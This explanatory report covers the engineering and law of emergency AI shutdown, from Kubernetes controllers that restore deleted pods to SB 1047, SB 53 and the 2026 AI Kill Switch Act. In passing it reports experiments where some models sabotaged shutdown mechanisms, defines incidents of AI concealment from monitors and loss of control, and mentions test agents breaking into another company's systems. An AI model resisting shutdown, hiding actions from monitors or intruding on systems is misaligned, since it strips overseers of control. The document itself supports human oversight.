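# Emergency shutdown of AI systems on cloud infrastructure: legal requirements and engineering design

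## What keeps an AI service running, and what does stopping it mean?

An emergency shutdown of an AI system means deliberately stopping a service already in use because its operator or a public authority thinks it is doing harm or is about to. Laws on the subject tend to be written as if a device could do this. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or something similar, and a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) says he thinks the image of a button or switch is misleading. Perez counts at least six places where somebody can halt an AI system that acts through other software. Different firms usually control these places, and a halt at one can leave the rest of the system running.

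Large online services rely on software that keeps them running. It restarts programs that crash, moves them off broken machines and sends users to a spare site when the main one fails. If someone shuts down part of an AI service in an emergency, this software may bring it back within seconds.

### The parts of a running service

An AI model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The files do nothing on their own. A program called a model server loads the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and uses them to compute answers to requests, a process called inference. A busy service runs many identical copies of its model server.

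Each copy runs in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, and isolates it from other programs. An orchestrator is software that places programs on a group of machines and keeps them running. Kubernetes, the best-known orchestrator, manages containers in pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together. The Kubernetes documentation page *Pods* describes pods as disposable. Operators rarely create one by hand and do not expect any particular one to last.

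A pod runs on a node, which is a physical or virtual machine. A cluster consists of nodes and a control plane, which stores a description of what should be running (the desired state) and sends instructions to the nodes. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* lists the control plane's main parts: an API server, which instructions pass through; a database; a scheduler, which picks a node for each new pod; and a manager, which runs the controllers, programs that act whenever the cluster departs from the desired state. Each node also has a small agent, the kubelet, which keeps the node's containers running.

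Most companies rent the machines from a cloud provider. The provider bills the customer through a cloud account, which also carries the permission to create or destroy machines. The whole service depends on the data centre, the building that supplies the machines with electricity, cooling and network lines.

Not every AI service runs this way. The annual survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), the non-profit that hosts Kubernetes, found that 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference, while 44% of respondents run no AI work on it yet. CNCF has an interest in reporting high adoption, and its survey counts organisations, so it doesn't measure how much of the world's AI computing runs on Kubernetes. But rival orchestrators also restart what fails, so most of the reasoning applies to them too, even where the commands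 differ.

### An example deployment

Suppose a company runs 40 copies of a model server. Each copy needs 2 GPUs, and the cluster has 10 nodes with 8 GPUs each, so every node runs 4 copies and all 80 GPUs are in use. An autoscaler, a controller that changes the number of copies as demand changes, may reduce the number to 20 but no lower.

In a practice called GitOps, engineers keep the master copy of the desired state in a Git repository, which stores every past version of its files. A program in the cluster compares the cluster with the repository at regular intervals and overwrites any difference except in the number of copies, which the autoscaler sets. In the CNCF survey, 58% of organisations in the most advanced group used GitOps extensively, compared with 23% in a less advanced group, so it is common among the firms that run large systems.

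A second cluster in another region takes over the traffic if the first stops responding. The second cluster has its own control plane and its own entry in the repository.

Some of the service's users are agents. An agent here is a model plus a program that turns the model's output into actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or placing an order. These programs run outside the cluster, and each holds a token, a digital key that other services accept for one hour after it is issued.

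### How a killed copy comes back

Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to reach the temperature somebody has set. A controller continually compares records of pods with the state somebody has requested and acts to close any gap.

Now an operator deletes one of the 40 pods. The controller responsible for the copies detects that only 39 remain, compares this with the desired state of 40, and sends the API server a request to create another pod from a stored template. Anyone choosing where to intervene needs to know which component does what. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that the API server stores records and notifies the other components but does not determine what should run, and that the scheduler assigns pods to nodes but does not create them. The controller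 initiates the replacement. In this example, the scheduler finds the 2 GPUs freed by the deleted pod, the kubelet on that node starts the container, and the new server loads the weights and begins to take requests. The count is 40 again, and the controller takes no further action until the actual and desired states next differ.

Kubernetes can replace a deleted copy of a server within seconds. *Kubernetes*, a tutorial on the software developer site DZone, demonstrates this by deleting one of a web server's three copies (pods) and then listing the pods again. The replacement is already running and is five seconds old. A model server will take longer because it has to load many gigabytes of weights, but it will also return without anyone's intervention.

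A killed service can return without any motive in the model, and the web server in that demonstration contains no AI. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* page states that the controller replaces pods "deleted or terminated for any reason". The controller has no input for the reason, so a crash, a hardware fault and an emergency kill all reach it as the same count, 39. There is separate evidence that some models resist shutdown. Perez reviews experiments, with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those were staged tests and are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Automatic restoration, by contrast, happens all day in any large cluster, so an operator who sees a killed service return should suspect the orchestrator first.

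The controller for copies is one of several control loops. If only the program inside a container crashes, the kubelet restarts it in the same pod, a self-healing feature that Kubernetes documents. If a whole node fails, its 4 copies are lost. The controller creates 4 replacement pods, but in the example the other nine nodes are full, so the new pods wait. Educative's *Self-Heal from a Worker Node Failure* notes that the controllers for pods do not repair machines; on many clouds the provider's hosted Kubernetes service does that, and the waiting pods start once the new node joins.

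Taking a suspicious pod out of service to examine it can increase the number of running copies. An operator can do this by changing the pod's label, the tag the controller uses to identify it. The controller then stops counting that pod and creates a replacement. The suspicious copy keeps running, and the replacement becomes the forty-first as soon as 2 GPUs are free.

Disabling the loop itself does not help much either. In Kubernetes, if one controller fails, another part of the control plane can take over its work. If the whole control plane goes down, nothing new starts, but the pods already on the nodes keep running because each kubelet continues to manage its own containers.

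### Five meanings of "stopped"

A company that announces it has stopped a model may mean any of five things, and they come apart in practice.

The mildest form of stopping is to cut off users' access. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with the worldwide return of Fable 5 on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the bypass that prompted the order. The order concerned only access, and the weights clearly survived it. A model can lose all its outside users while every server stays up. Providers can also cut off a single user. Perez reports that China's 2023 rules for generative AI services allow a provider to suspend service to someone who uses it unlawfully, which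 leaves the system running for everyone else.

"Stopped" can also mean no inference, so the model computes no answers for anyone, including the company's own staff, its overnight batch jobs and any other AI system that calls the model. The servers may still be running with the weights in GPU memory, in which case changing one setting restarts the model. Perez notes that an agent may still carry out instructions the model issued before it stopped.

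In a third sense, stopping the service means that no process is running, so every model server has ended and the GPUs hold no weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, comes closest to this sense by defining "full shutdown" as the cessation of operation. Stopping every server is hard because, in the example, that includes the 40 copies, whatever runs in the second cluster, and any test copy that an engineer started last month and forgot. The weights are still on disk, and so is the desired state that specifies 40 servers.

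Stopping an AI service also requires removing its authority to act. Perez points out something many discussions of kill switches miss, which is that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the mail account sends it. An agent's program with 50 minutes left on its access token can therefore keep working through the steps it already has after every model server has shut down. Queued orders and jobs scheduled for midnight can also go ahead. These are late effects, actions that take place after a stop because somebody queued, scheduled or delegated them before it. They end only when the keys stop working and someone has cancelled the pending work. The separation between model and program is somewhat reassuring if a model resists a stop, because the program is conventional software and an operator can revoke its key or cut its connection whatever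 the model writes.

The last meaning of stopping an AI service is that the model's weights no longer exist. If the company controls every copy, deletion is the only kind of stop that a restart cannot undo. Emergencies seldom call for it, because it destroys evidence of what went wrong and a backup or stolen copy could still be run. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve weights when the government orders a stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for handling systems that have escaped human control, also accepts that such a system may survive in a contained state, provided it can no longer operate freely by the time recovery begins.

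Doing one of these does not necessarily accomplish the ones before it. Deleting the weight files from disk does not stop a server that has already loaded them. Shutting down every server leaves the access tokens valid. An operator can also revoke all of an agent's keys while leaving the model running, which may be the better choice when hospitals or emergency services depend on its answers.

### Stops that hold and stops that do not

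A latched stop stays in force until an authorised person deliberately resets it. The emergency button on a factory machine works this way. It stays down until someone releases it, and releasing it does not by itself start the machine. By contrast, a stop that contradicts the desired state lasts only until a controller next runs its loop and undoes it.

In the example deployment, most of the obvious commands are of the second kind. Deleting all 40 pods stops the service only until their replacements have loaded the weights, which they do in parallel. Cutting the number of copies to 10 also fails, because the autoscaler raises it to its minimum of 20, or higher if demand is high. Deleting the record that calls for the copies removes the pods and leaves the controller with nothing to restore, but the program that watches the Git repository soon detects that the record is missing and recreates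 it. Changing the repository keeps the service stopped in the first cluster, but by then that cluster has stopped responding and the users' traffic has moved to the second.

The cluster carries out each of these commands, but none of the commands records "off" in a place where all the programs that restore the service will follow it and none can overwrite it. Most of the work of making a latching stop is finding or building such a place.

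A shutdown can stay in force without reaching every part of the service. An operator could latch the model servers off in both clusters while agents keep working for the last hour that their tokens are valid. A latch also need not be permanent. Someone will usually want the service back, and resetting the latch needs as much care as the stop. Perez interprets the staged return of Anthropic's models in June as a reopening that depended on evidence, and observes that existing legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely omit how to restore service.

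### Where a stop can act

Perez's six sites are the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. An operator will find it more useful to divide the system into five layers that a person can switch off: the workload (the pods and the records that specify them), the node, the credential, the cloud account and electrical power. For each layer, the operator needs to know what stops, what keeps running and what restarts the service.

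Shutting down a lower layer, such as the power supply, is less selective but not necessarily final. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) reports that in July 2024 a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States led data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup supplies at the same moment. They stopped drawing power from the grid but still had electricity. According to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of how AI data centres use power, a site may respond to a grid fault by staying connected, shifting part of its demand to local storage or disconnecting from the grid entirely, and it may reconnect soon afterwards.

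Shutdown at any layer also does not affect work that has already left the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off a model on known infrastructure is a practical safeguard, but this may not stop a wider process in which other people and systems have already acted on the model's output. The table therefore lists only what could restore the service itself.

| Layer | Who can act | What may restore the service |
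|---|---|---|
| Workload | The service's operators; anyone who can write to the control plane or the Git repository | Controllers; the autoscaler's floor; the program that enforces the repository; the second cluster |
| Node | Cluster administrators; the cloud provider | Controllers that start the pods on other nodes; a hosted service that supplies a new machine |
| Credential | Whoever issues the keys; owners of the services that accept them | Automatic renewal of tokens; another key that nobody revoked |
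| Account | The account's owner; the cloud provider | Reinstatement of the account; copies under another account or provider |
| Power | The data centre's operator; the electricity utility | Batteries and generators; machines that start when power returns; a second site |

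## What did California's SB 1047 mean by "full shutdown"?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to switch them off. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It never became law, so no court has interpreted it. The bill is still useful because it defines what stopping an AI model consists of, and legislators revised that definition three times in five months as people found problems with it.

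### The definition

The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines "full shutdown" as the "cessation of operation" of all of the following: the training of a covered model, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

A covered model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. In June 2024 the operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for legislators from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) could also produce a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state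 agency could have changed the operations thresholds, while the dollar amounts would only have risen with inflation.

A derivative is, roughly, a copy. The bill lists unmodified copies, copies altered without fine-tuning, copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. If the model in the example deployment were a covered model, its derivatives would include the 40 running copies, the copies in the second cluster, and the engineer's forgotten test copy.

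The clause on fine-tuned copies has an odd gap. It covers a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning can cost far less than that, and a cheaply fine-tuned copy doesn't fit the clause. A court might have treated such a copy as covered anyway, since its original training still passed the 10^26-operation threshold, but the bill left this unclear for a company running a dozen fine-tuned versions alongside the original.

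The bill doesn't define "controlled". The word plainly includes copies on the developer's own machines, and almost certainly those on machines the developer rents, because it can stop both. It doesn't include copies that a stranger has downloaded or a thief has taken. Other cases are unclear, such as when a developer licenses its model to a cloud provider that runs it for the provider's own customers. The developer may have a contractual right to demand that the provider withdraw the model, but no means of stopping the servers itself. The bill gives no test for whether such a right amounts to control.

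The limit to controlled copies also matters when a model escapes, which is the scenario people often have in mind when they ask for a kill switch. A copy running on machines the developer can't reach is no longer under its control in any ordinary sense, so the developer could carry out a full shutdown while that copy kept running. The bill does count the "escape" of a model's weights as a safety incident, which the developer must report to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

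### What developers would have had to do

The bill required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. This timing follows from the definition of full shutdown, which includes stopping the training run. A developer that added this capability only when it was ready to release the model would have had no way to halt a training run that went wrong.

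The bill required each developer to set its own conditions for a full shutdown, rather than listing events that would trigger one. The developer had to describe these conditions in detail in a written safety and security protocol and publish a copy with only limited redactions. The Attorney General could ask for the full version. Developers also had to make sure that their staff followed the protocol as written, which made the conditions binding. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A developer that set very narrow conditions would rarely have had to shut anything down under its protocol, although a separate clause prohibited it from offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

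The bill also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would do serious damage to security, the economy, public health or safety in California. It did not prescribe what the developer should then decide. The same clause mentions shutting down "particular covered model derivatives", so the drafters seem to have expected that a developer might stop some copies before others. In practice, a developer would have needed a way to stop selected copies as well as all of them, and a current list of which hospitals or utilities relied on which copies.

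The Attorney General could seek a fine from a developer if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. If a developer had not built a shutdown capability but its model had caused no such harm or threat, a court could order it to build one but could not impose this fine.

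### The separate duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 would also have required the owners of computing clusters to be able to stop a customer's model. The bill defines a "computing cluster" as a set of machines connected by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, that can train AI. A cluster at that minimum capacity, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower than that.

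The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown of any resources" those customers were using to train or operate models. The word "operate" extends the duty to inference. Because the clause refers to "models" rather than "covered models", it applies to any model such a customer trains or runs. The bill's definition of "full shutdown" fits this duty awkwardly, because it concerns models and their derivatives, while a cluster operator would be shutting down machines.

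Even so, this duty might have missed the example deployment. If each of its 80 GPUs performs about 10^15 operations per second, the total is 8 × 10^16, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The provider's whole data centre could easily exceed the threshold, but the duty applied only when a customer used resources "sufficient to train a covered model", and 80 such GPUs would need about 40 years to do that. The clause set no time limit, so read literally it could cover even these GPUs. A more natural reading is that the duty applied only to customers renting at the scale of a training run, and that a provider did not need to be able to shut down a modest inference service.

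The fines here were small. An operator would have faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. For a provider renting out $100 million worth of computing for one training run, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been 0.05% of that amount.

### How the definition narrowed

The early drafts were much broader. In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described a duty to build a full shutdown "or a 'kill switch'", and a duty on cluster operators to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency". The 8 April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined full shutdown as ending the operation of a covered model, and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device in the custody, control or possession of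 "a person", without specifying which person. Read literally, this definition would have required a developer to be able to stop its model on anybody's machine. LegiScan's bill history, *CA SB1047*, shows that the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, when this wording was still in it.

The table sets out what changed afterwards.

| Version | What had to stop | Whose copies |
|---|---|---|
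| 8 April 2024 | A covered model, with all copies and derivatives | Those held by "a person", including on rented machines |
| 5 June 2024 | The same | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licensed models |
| 18 June 2024 (committee amendments) | *Any* of: training, a covered model, the derivatives | Derivatives only if a developer controlled them; no such limit for the model |
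| August 2024 (final) | *All* of: training, the model, the derivatives | Model and derivatives only if a developer controlled them |

The amendments of 18 June had two faults, which the final text corrected. If stopping "any" item on the list counted as a full shutdown, a developer could have complied by pausing a training run while its public service kept running. Also, the list's second item was "a covered model", with no mention of control, although the committee's staff said developers would only have to shut down models they controlled.

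Another change in June closed a loophole. The previous version exempted derivatives from most of the bill's requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it unchanged to other hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. If a service ran only copies, most of the shutdown duty would not have applied to it. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both the model and its derivatives.

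### The objection from open-weight developers

Some developers release open-weight models, often called open-source, whose weights anyone can download and run. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has no connection to that copy and no way of knowing where it runs. An open-weight developer therefore can't meet a duty to be able to stop every copy, except by never releasing the weights.

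The June draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) tried to deal with this by excluding models that people had obtained under a licence that the licensor did not grant "on a discretionary basis" and that the parties had not separately negotiated. That describes an open licence, which anyone can accept. It might also describe the standard terms that a customer accepts before using a hosted chatbot, and a full shutdown ought to include that service.

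The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, called the licensing exception hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". In the passage that the committee quotes, the Chamber argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for later uses they could not control, and that this would make it harder to release models openly. It thought the user who meant to do harm should be liable instead. The Chamber's complaint about the drafting was fair, but its argument about liability goes well beyond shutdown, since a developer may be able to foresee some misuse even if it can't switch off the misuser's copy.

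The committee replaced the licensing test with one based on control. It explained that developers could now put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than in the model itself, and that derivatives outside the developer's control no longer counted. Wiener accepted the amendments at the committee's hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. The change was sensible. A switch inside the weights would be a weak safeguard anyway, because whoever holds the weights can alter them and choose the software that runs them.

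The drawback of this definition is that copies outside the developer's control can keep running. A developer could release a covered model's weights, learn a month later that the model was dangerous, and fully meet the definition by shutting down its own servers, even as thousands of other people kept running the model. For open-weight models, the bill therefore relied mostly on its pre-release rules, which required the developer to test the model and barred it from publishing the model if the risk was unreasonable.

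The cluster operator's duty would have filled part of this gap. Operators would have had to be able to shut down a large customer's models no matter who had trained them, including downloaded copies that the original developer could not stop. This would have worked only for customers renting computing power on the scale of a training run, in clusters under California's jurisdiction. Neither duty would have covered someone running the model on a few machines of their own.

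### Would the service have to stay off?

Suppose the company in the example deployment has trained a covered model and decides to carry out a full shutdown. An operator deletes all 40 pods, and the controller replaces them.

It is debatable whether a stop that a controller reverses within minutes would have been a "cessation of operation". The bill's final text sets no minimum duration, doesn't address automatic restoration, and doesn't specify who may restart the model or on what evidence. A developer could argue that every copy did stop. But few people would say a shop had ceased operating because it closed for two minutes, and the bill's purpose of preventing catastrophic harm would make little sense if a controller could undo the stop. A court would probably have rejected the developer's argument and required a stop that at least outlasts the software's own attempts to reverse it. That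 is an inference from ordinary usage and the bill's purpose, and even this reading would not require a latched stop. An engineer who restarted the service the next morning would not have broken any rule about full shutdown, but might have broken the rule against offering a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

The definition is clearer about how much has to stop. Blocking outside users isn't enough, because the model still operates for the company's own staff and batch jobs. Stopping the first cluster isn't enough if the second takes over. A server that holds the weights in memory but answers no requests is a harder case, because it's unclear whether the model has stopped operating or is only idle. The definition never included deleting the weights. The April draft let a court order deletion in addition to a full shutdown, and the final text doesn't mention deletion by name.

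The definition of "full shutdown" mostly excludes agents. It includes a copy of the model "combined with other software", which describes an agent fairly well, so a developer that ran agents itself would arguably have had to stop them too. Agents run by customers are not under the developer's control, and any that keep working after the shutdown because their access tokens are still valid do so without the model. The bill has no provision on withdrawing credentials or cancelling queued work.

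The bill also set no time limit for "promptly". The drafters wrote deadlines elsewhere, such as 72 hours to report an incident and 30 days to publish a changed protocol, so they presumably left this one open on purpose. Developers had to take account of industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so "promptly" might well have come to mean whatever comparable developers could manage. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check them, which would have pushed each developer towards setting its own time limit.

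A time limit would have raised the question of when a shutdown is complete. Deleting the pods takes seconds, but a lasting shutdown in both clusters could take many minutes to carry out and confirm. A developer that measured only the time until the last pod ended would report a short shutdown time even if the shutdown didn't last.

### The veto

The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not include shutdown among Newsom's reasons for refusing to sign the bill. Newsom's main objection was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. The governor also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large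 system. Newsom called for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and warned against holding back innovation.

Newsom's veto message says that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. The shutdown duty was publicly known at the time, since the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the bill would have required firms to be able to turn off models they directly control. Newsom's silence on the duty is therefore weak evidence of whether he approved of it, and the veto can't be cited as a finding that a shutdown requirement is unworkable. His complaint about model size does apply to the duty, though, because a developer whose model fell below the threshold would not have had to be able to shut it down, however dangerous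 it was.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The next year Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that concentrates on disclosure. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed that large developers publish whether they had "the ability to promptly shut down copies" of models they owned and controlled. The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, this would not require developers to have the ability, so a developer without it could comply by saying so. The committee also acknowledged a limit that SB 1047 had accepted a year earlier, which is that open-weight models are beyond their developers' control and nobody can require a full shutdown of them.

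Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, drops even the duty to disclose whether one can shut a model down. It also omits the duty to be able to do so and the cluster operator's duty.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It dropped the $100 million training cost and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority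 if lives are in imminent danger. SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

SB 53 can still require a large developer to follow a shutdown procedure if the developer includes one in its published framework, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which late amendments cut from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer whose framework describes a different incident response and omits shutdown doesn't violate SB 53 by being unable to switch its model off.

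## Which laws and bills now require that an AI system can be stopped?

No US federal law requires a company to be able to stop its AI system. The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam have laws aimed at stopping a running AI system, though each omits something an operator would need. Congress has had two bills on the subject in 2026. The House bill would allow the government to order a company to shut its system down, while the Senate bill would leave that decision to the company.

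### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, make rules on shutdown and issue emergency orders. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

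The bill covers a company that operates a covered technology, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company in the example deployment would need to earn over $6 million a year from each of its 80 GPUs to reach $500 million, so in practice the bill applies to deployments with many more GPUs. The thresholds could change because the Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

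Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary thinks could lead to a serious incident, or that breaks the law or the terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

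The third capability probably takes the most preparation, because a pattern of use may involve thousands of accounts and a company must be able to recognise the pattern before it can block it.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate a risk is. A company might slow the model's inference, restrict access, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, provided the backup has been kept ready. Milder measures can fail for the same reason that deleting pods does, since an autoscaler may reverse a cut in the number of copies.

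#### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
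- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The threshold of ten deaths is high, but a loss-of-control scenario requires no harm. The bill defines such a scenario more broadly than *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), which describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill mentions high-stakes settings, altered safety restrictions and unauthorised access to weights only as examples, so an agent that pursued the wrong goal while tidying a spreadsheet could arguably meet the definition. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the order be proportionate.

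The sabotage clause doesn't specify who or what must interfere. Read literally, it might cover a Kubernetes controller that replaces pods after an operator deletes them to shut down a service. A court would probably expect something closer to resistance than routine software behavior, but a company could avoid the argument by making sure that a shutdown stays in effect until someone deliberately reverses it.

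Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. That is slow for an emergency power that depends on the government knowing what has happened. California's SB 53 allows only 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

#### What happens after an order

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding that an incident had occurred. An order could then require the company to use any of the four capabilities or take some other proportionate action. As soon as practicable, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system produces about its own activity), notify operators and users, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order.

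The duty to preserve telemetry affects how a company should stop an AI system. Logs kept only inside a pod usually disappear with the pod, so the company has to send them elsewhere while the service is still running. Cutting the power is even riskier. Perez warns that it may destroy or corrupt the logs.

Once the company confirmed the shutdown, the Secretary would have to verify it through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. SB 1047 had no comparable check on individual shutdowns. But the new bill sets no deadline for the verification and doesn't require a follow-up check, so a service could pass and be running again a day later.

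A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failing to decide would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model could lose a full year of that revenue in 25 days. The Secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty, and would have to consider factors such as culpability and good-faith efforts to comply.

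Under another clause, a trivial violation, or a "technical defect" that results in a violation, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause makes no exception for emergency orders, so if automatic restoration brought a model back after an order, the company could call the restart a technical defect and claim 30 days to fix it. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this, and a short amendment would fix it.

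### What the bill leaves out

The bill never defines "shut down". Because it lists shutting down separately from stopping inference and ending access, the term presumably means something more than either. It most likely means stopping every model server, since the duty to preserve weights rules out deleting them. It is unclear whether a company must also stop a training run, a standby cluster or copies on a partner's machines. SB 1047's definition was better because it at least named training and derivatives. The department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down 180 days after enactment, 90 days after the binding rule is due.

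Perez observes that the bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. A company that needed three weeks to fix a fault would have missed the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration, and the bill gives it no other way to ask the department for permission to reopen. The bill also doesn't require anyone to disable software that might restart the service without the department's approval.

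The bill's exclusion of testing is a more visible gap. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

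The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that agents on the open internet are no longer being red-teamed. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applies. Some exclusion makes sense, because otherwise a laboratory that provoked a model into sabotage under safe conditions would have to report its own experiment as an incident. An exclusion limited to what happens inside the test environment would prevent this without covering escapes.

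The requirement to offer the technology to third parties creates a similar problem for models that a company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast interprets this as limiting the bill to systems offered to others. The bill may apply more broadly, because the requirement appears in its definition of a covered company but not in its definition of a covered technology. A company that is covered because of its public model might then have the same duties for an unreleased one, but a company that offered nothing to outsiders would have none, however capable its model was.

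Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights, so a later rule might try to include some open-weight developers. Such a rule could not give them control over copies they have already released.

The bill covers agents slightly better than SB 1047 did. Its definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI, so a covered company's own agents would plausibly count. A customer's agents would be covered only if the customer also met the revenue threshold. None of the four capabilities concerns revoking an agent's tokens or cancelling its queued work. Perez adds that the emergency orders are addressed to the company operating the technology, not to the firms that supply its computing power.

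### Senator Kennedy's bill, and where both bills stand

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it.

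On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Paul thought an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Kennedy turned down Paul's offer of a bipartisan committee to study the risks, arguing that another study could cause further delay.

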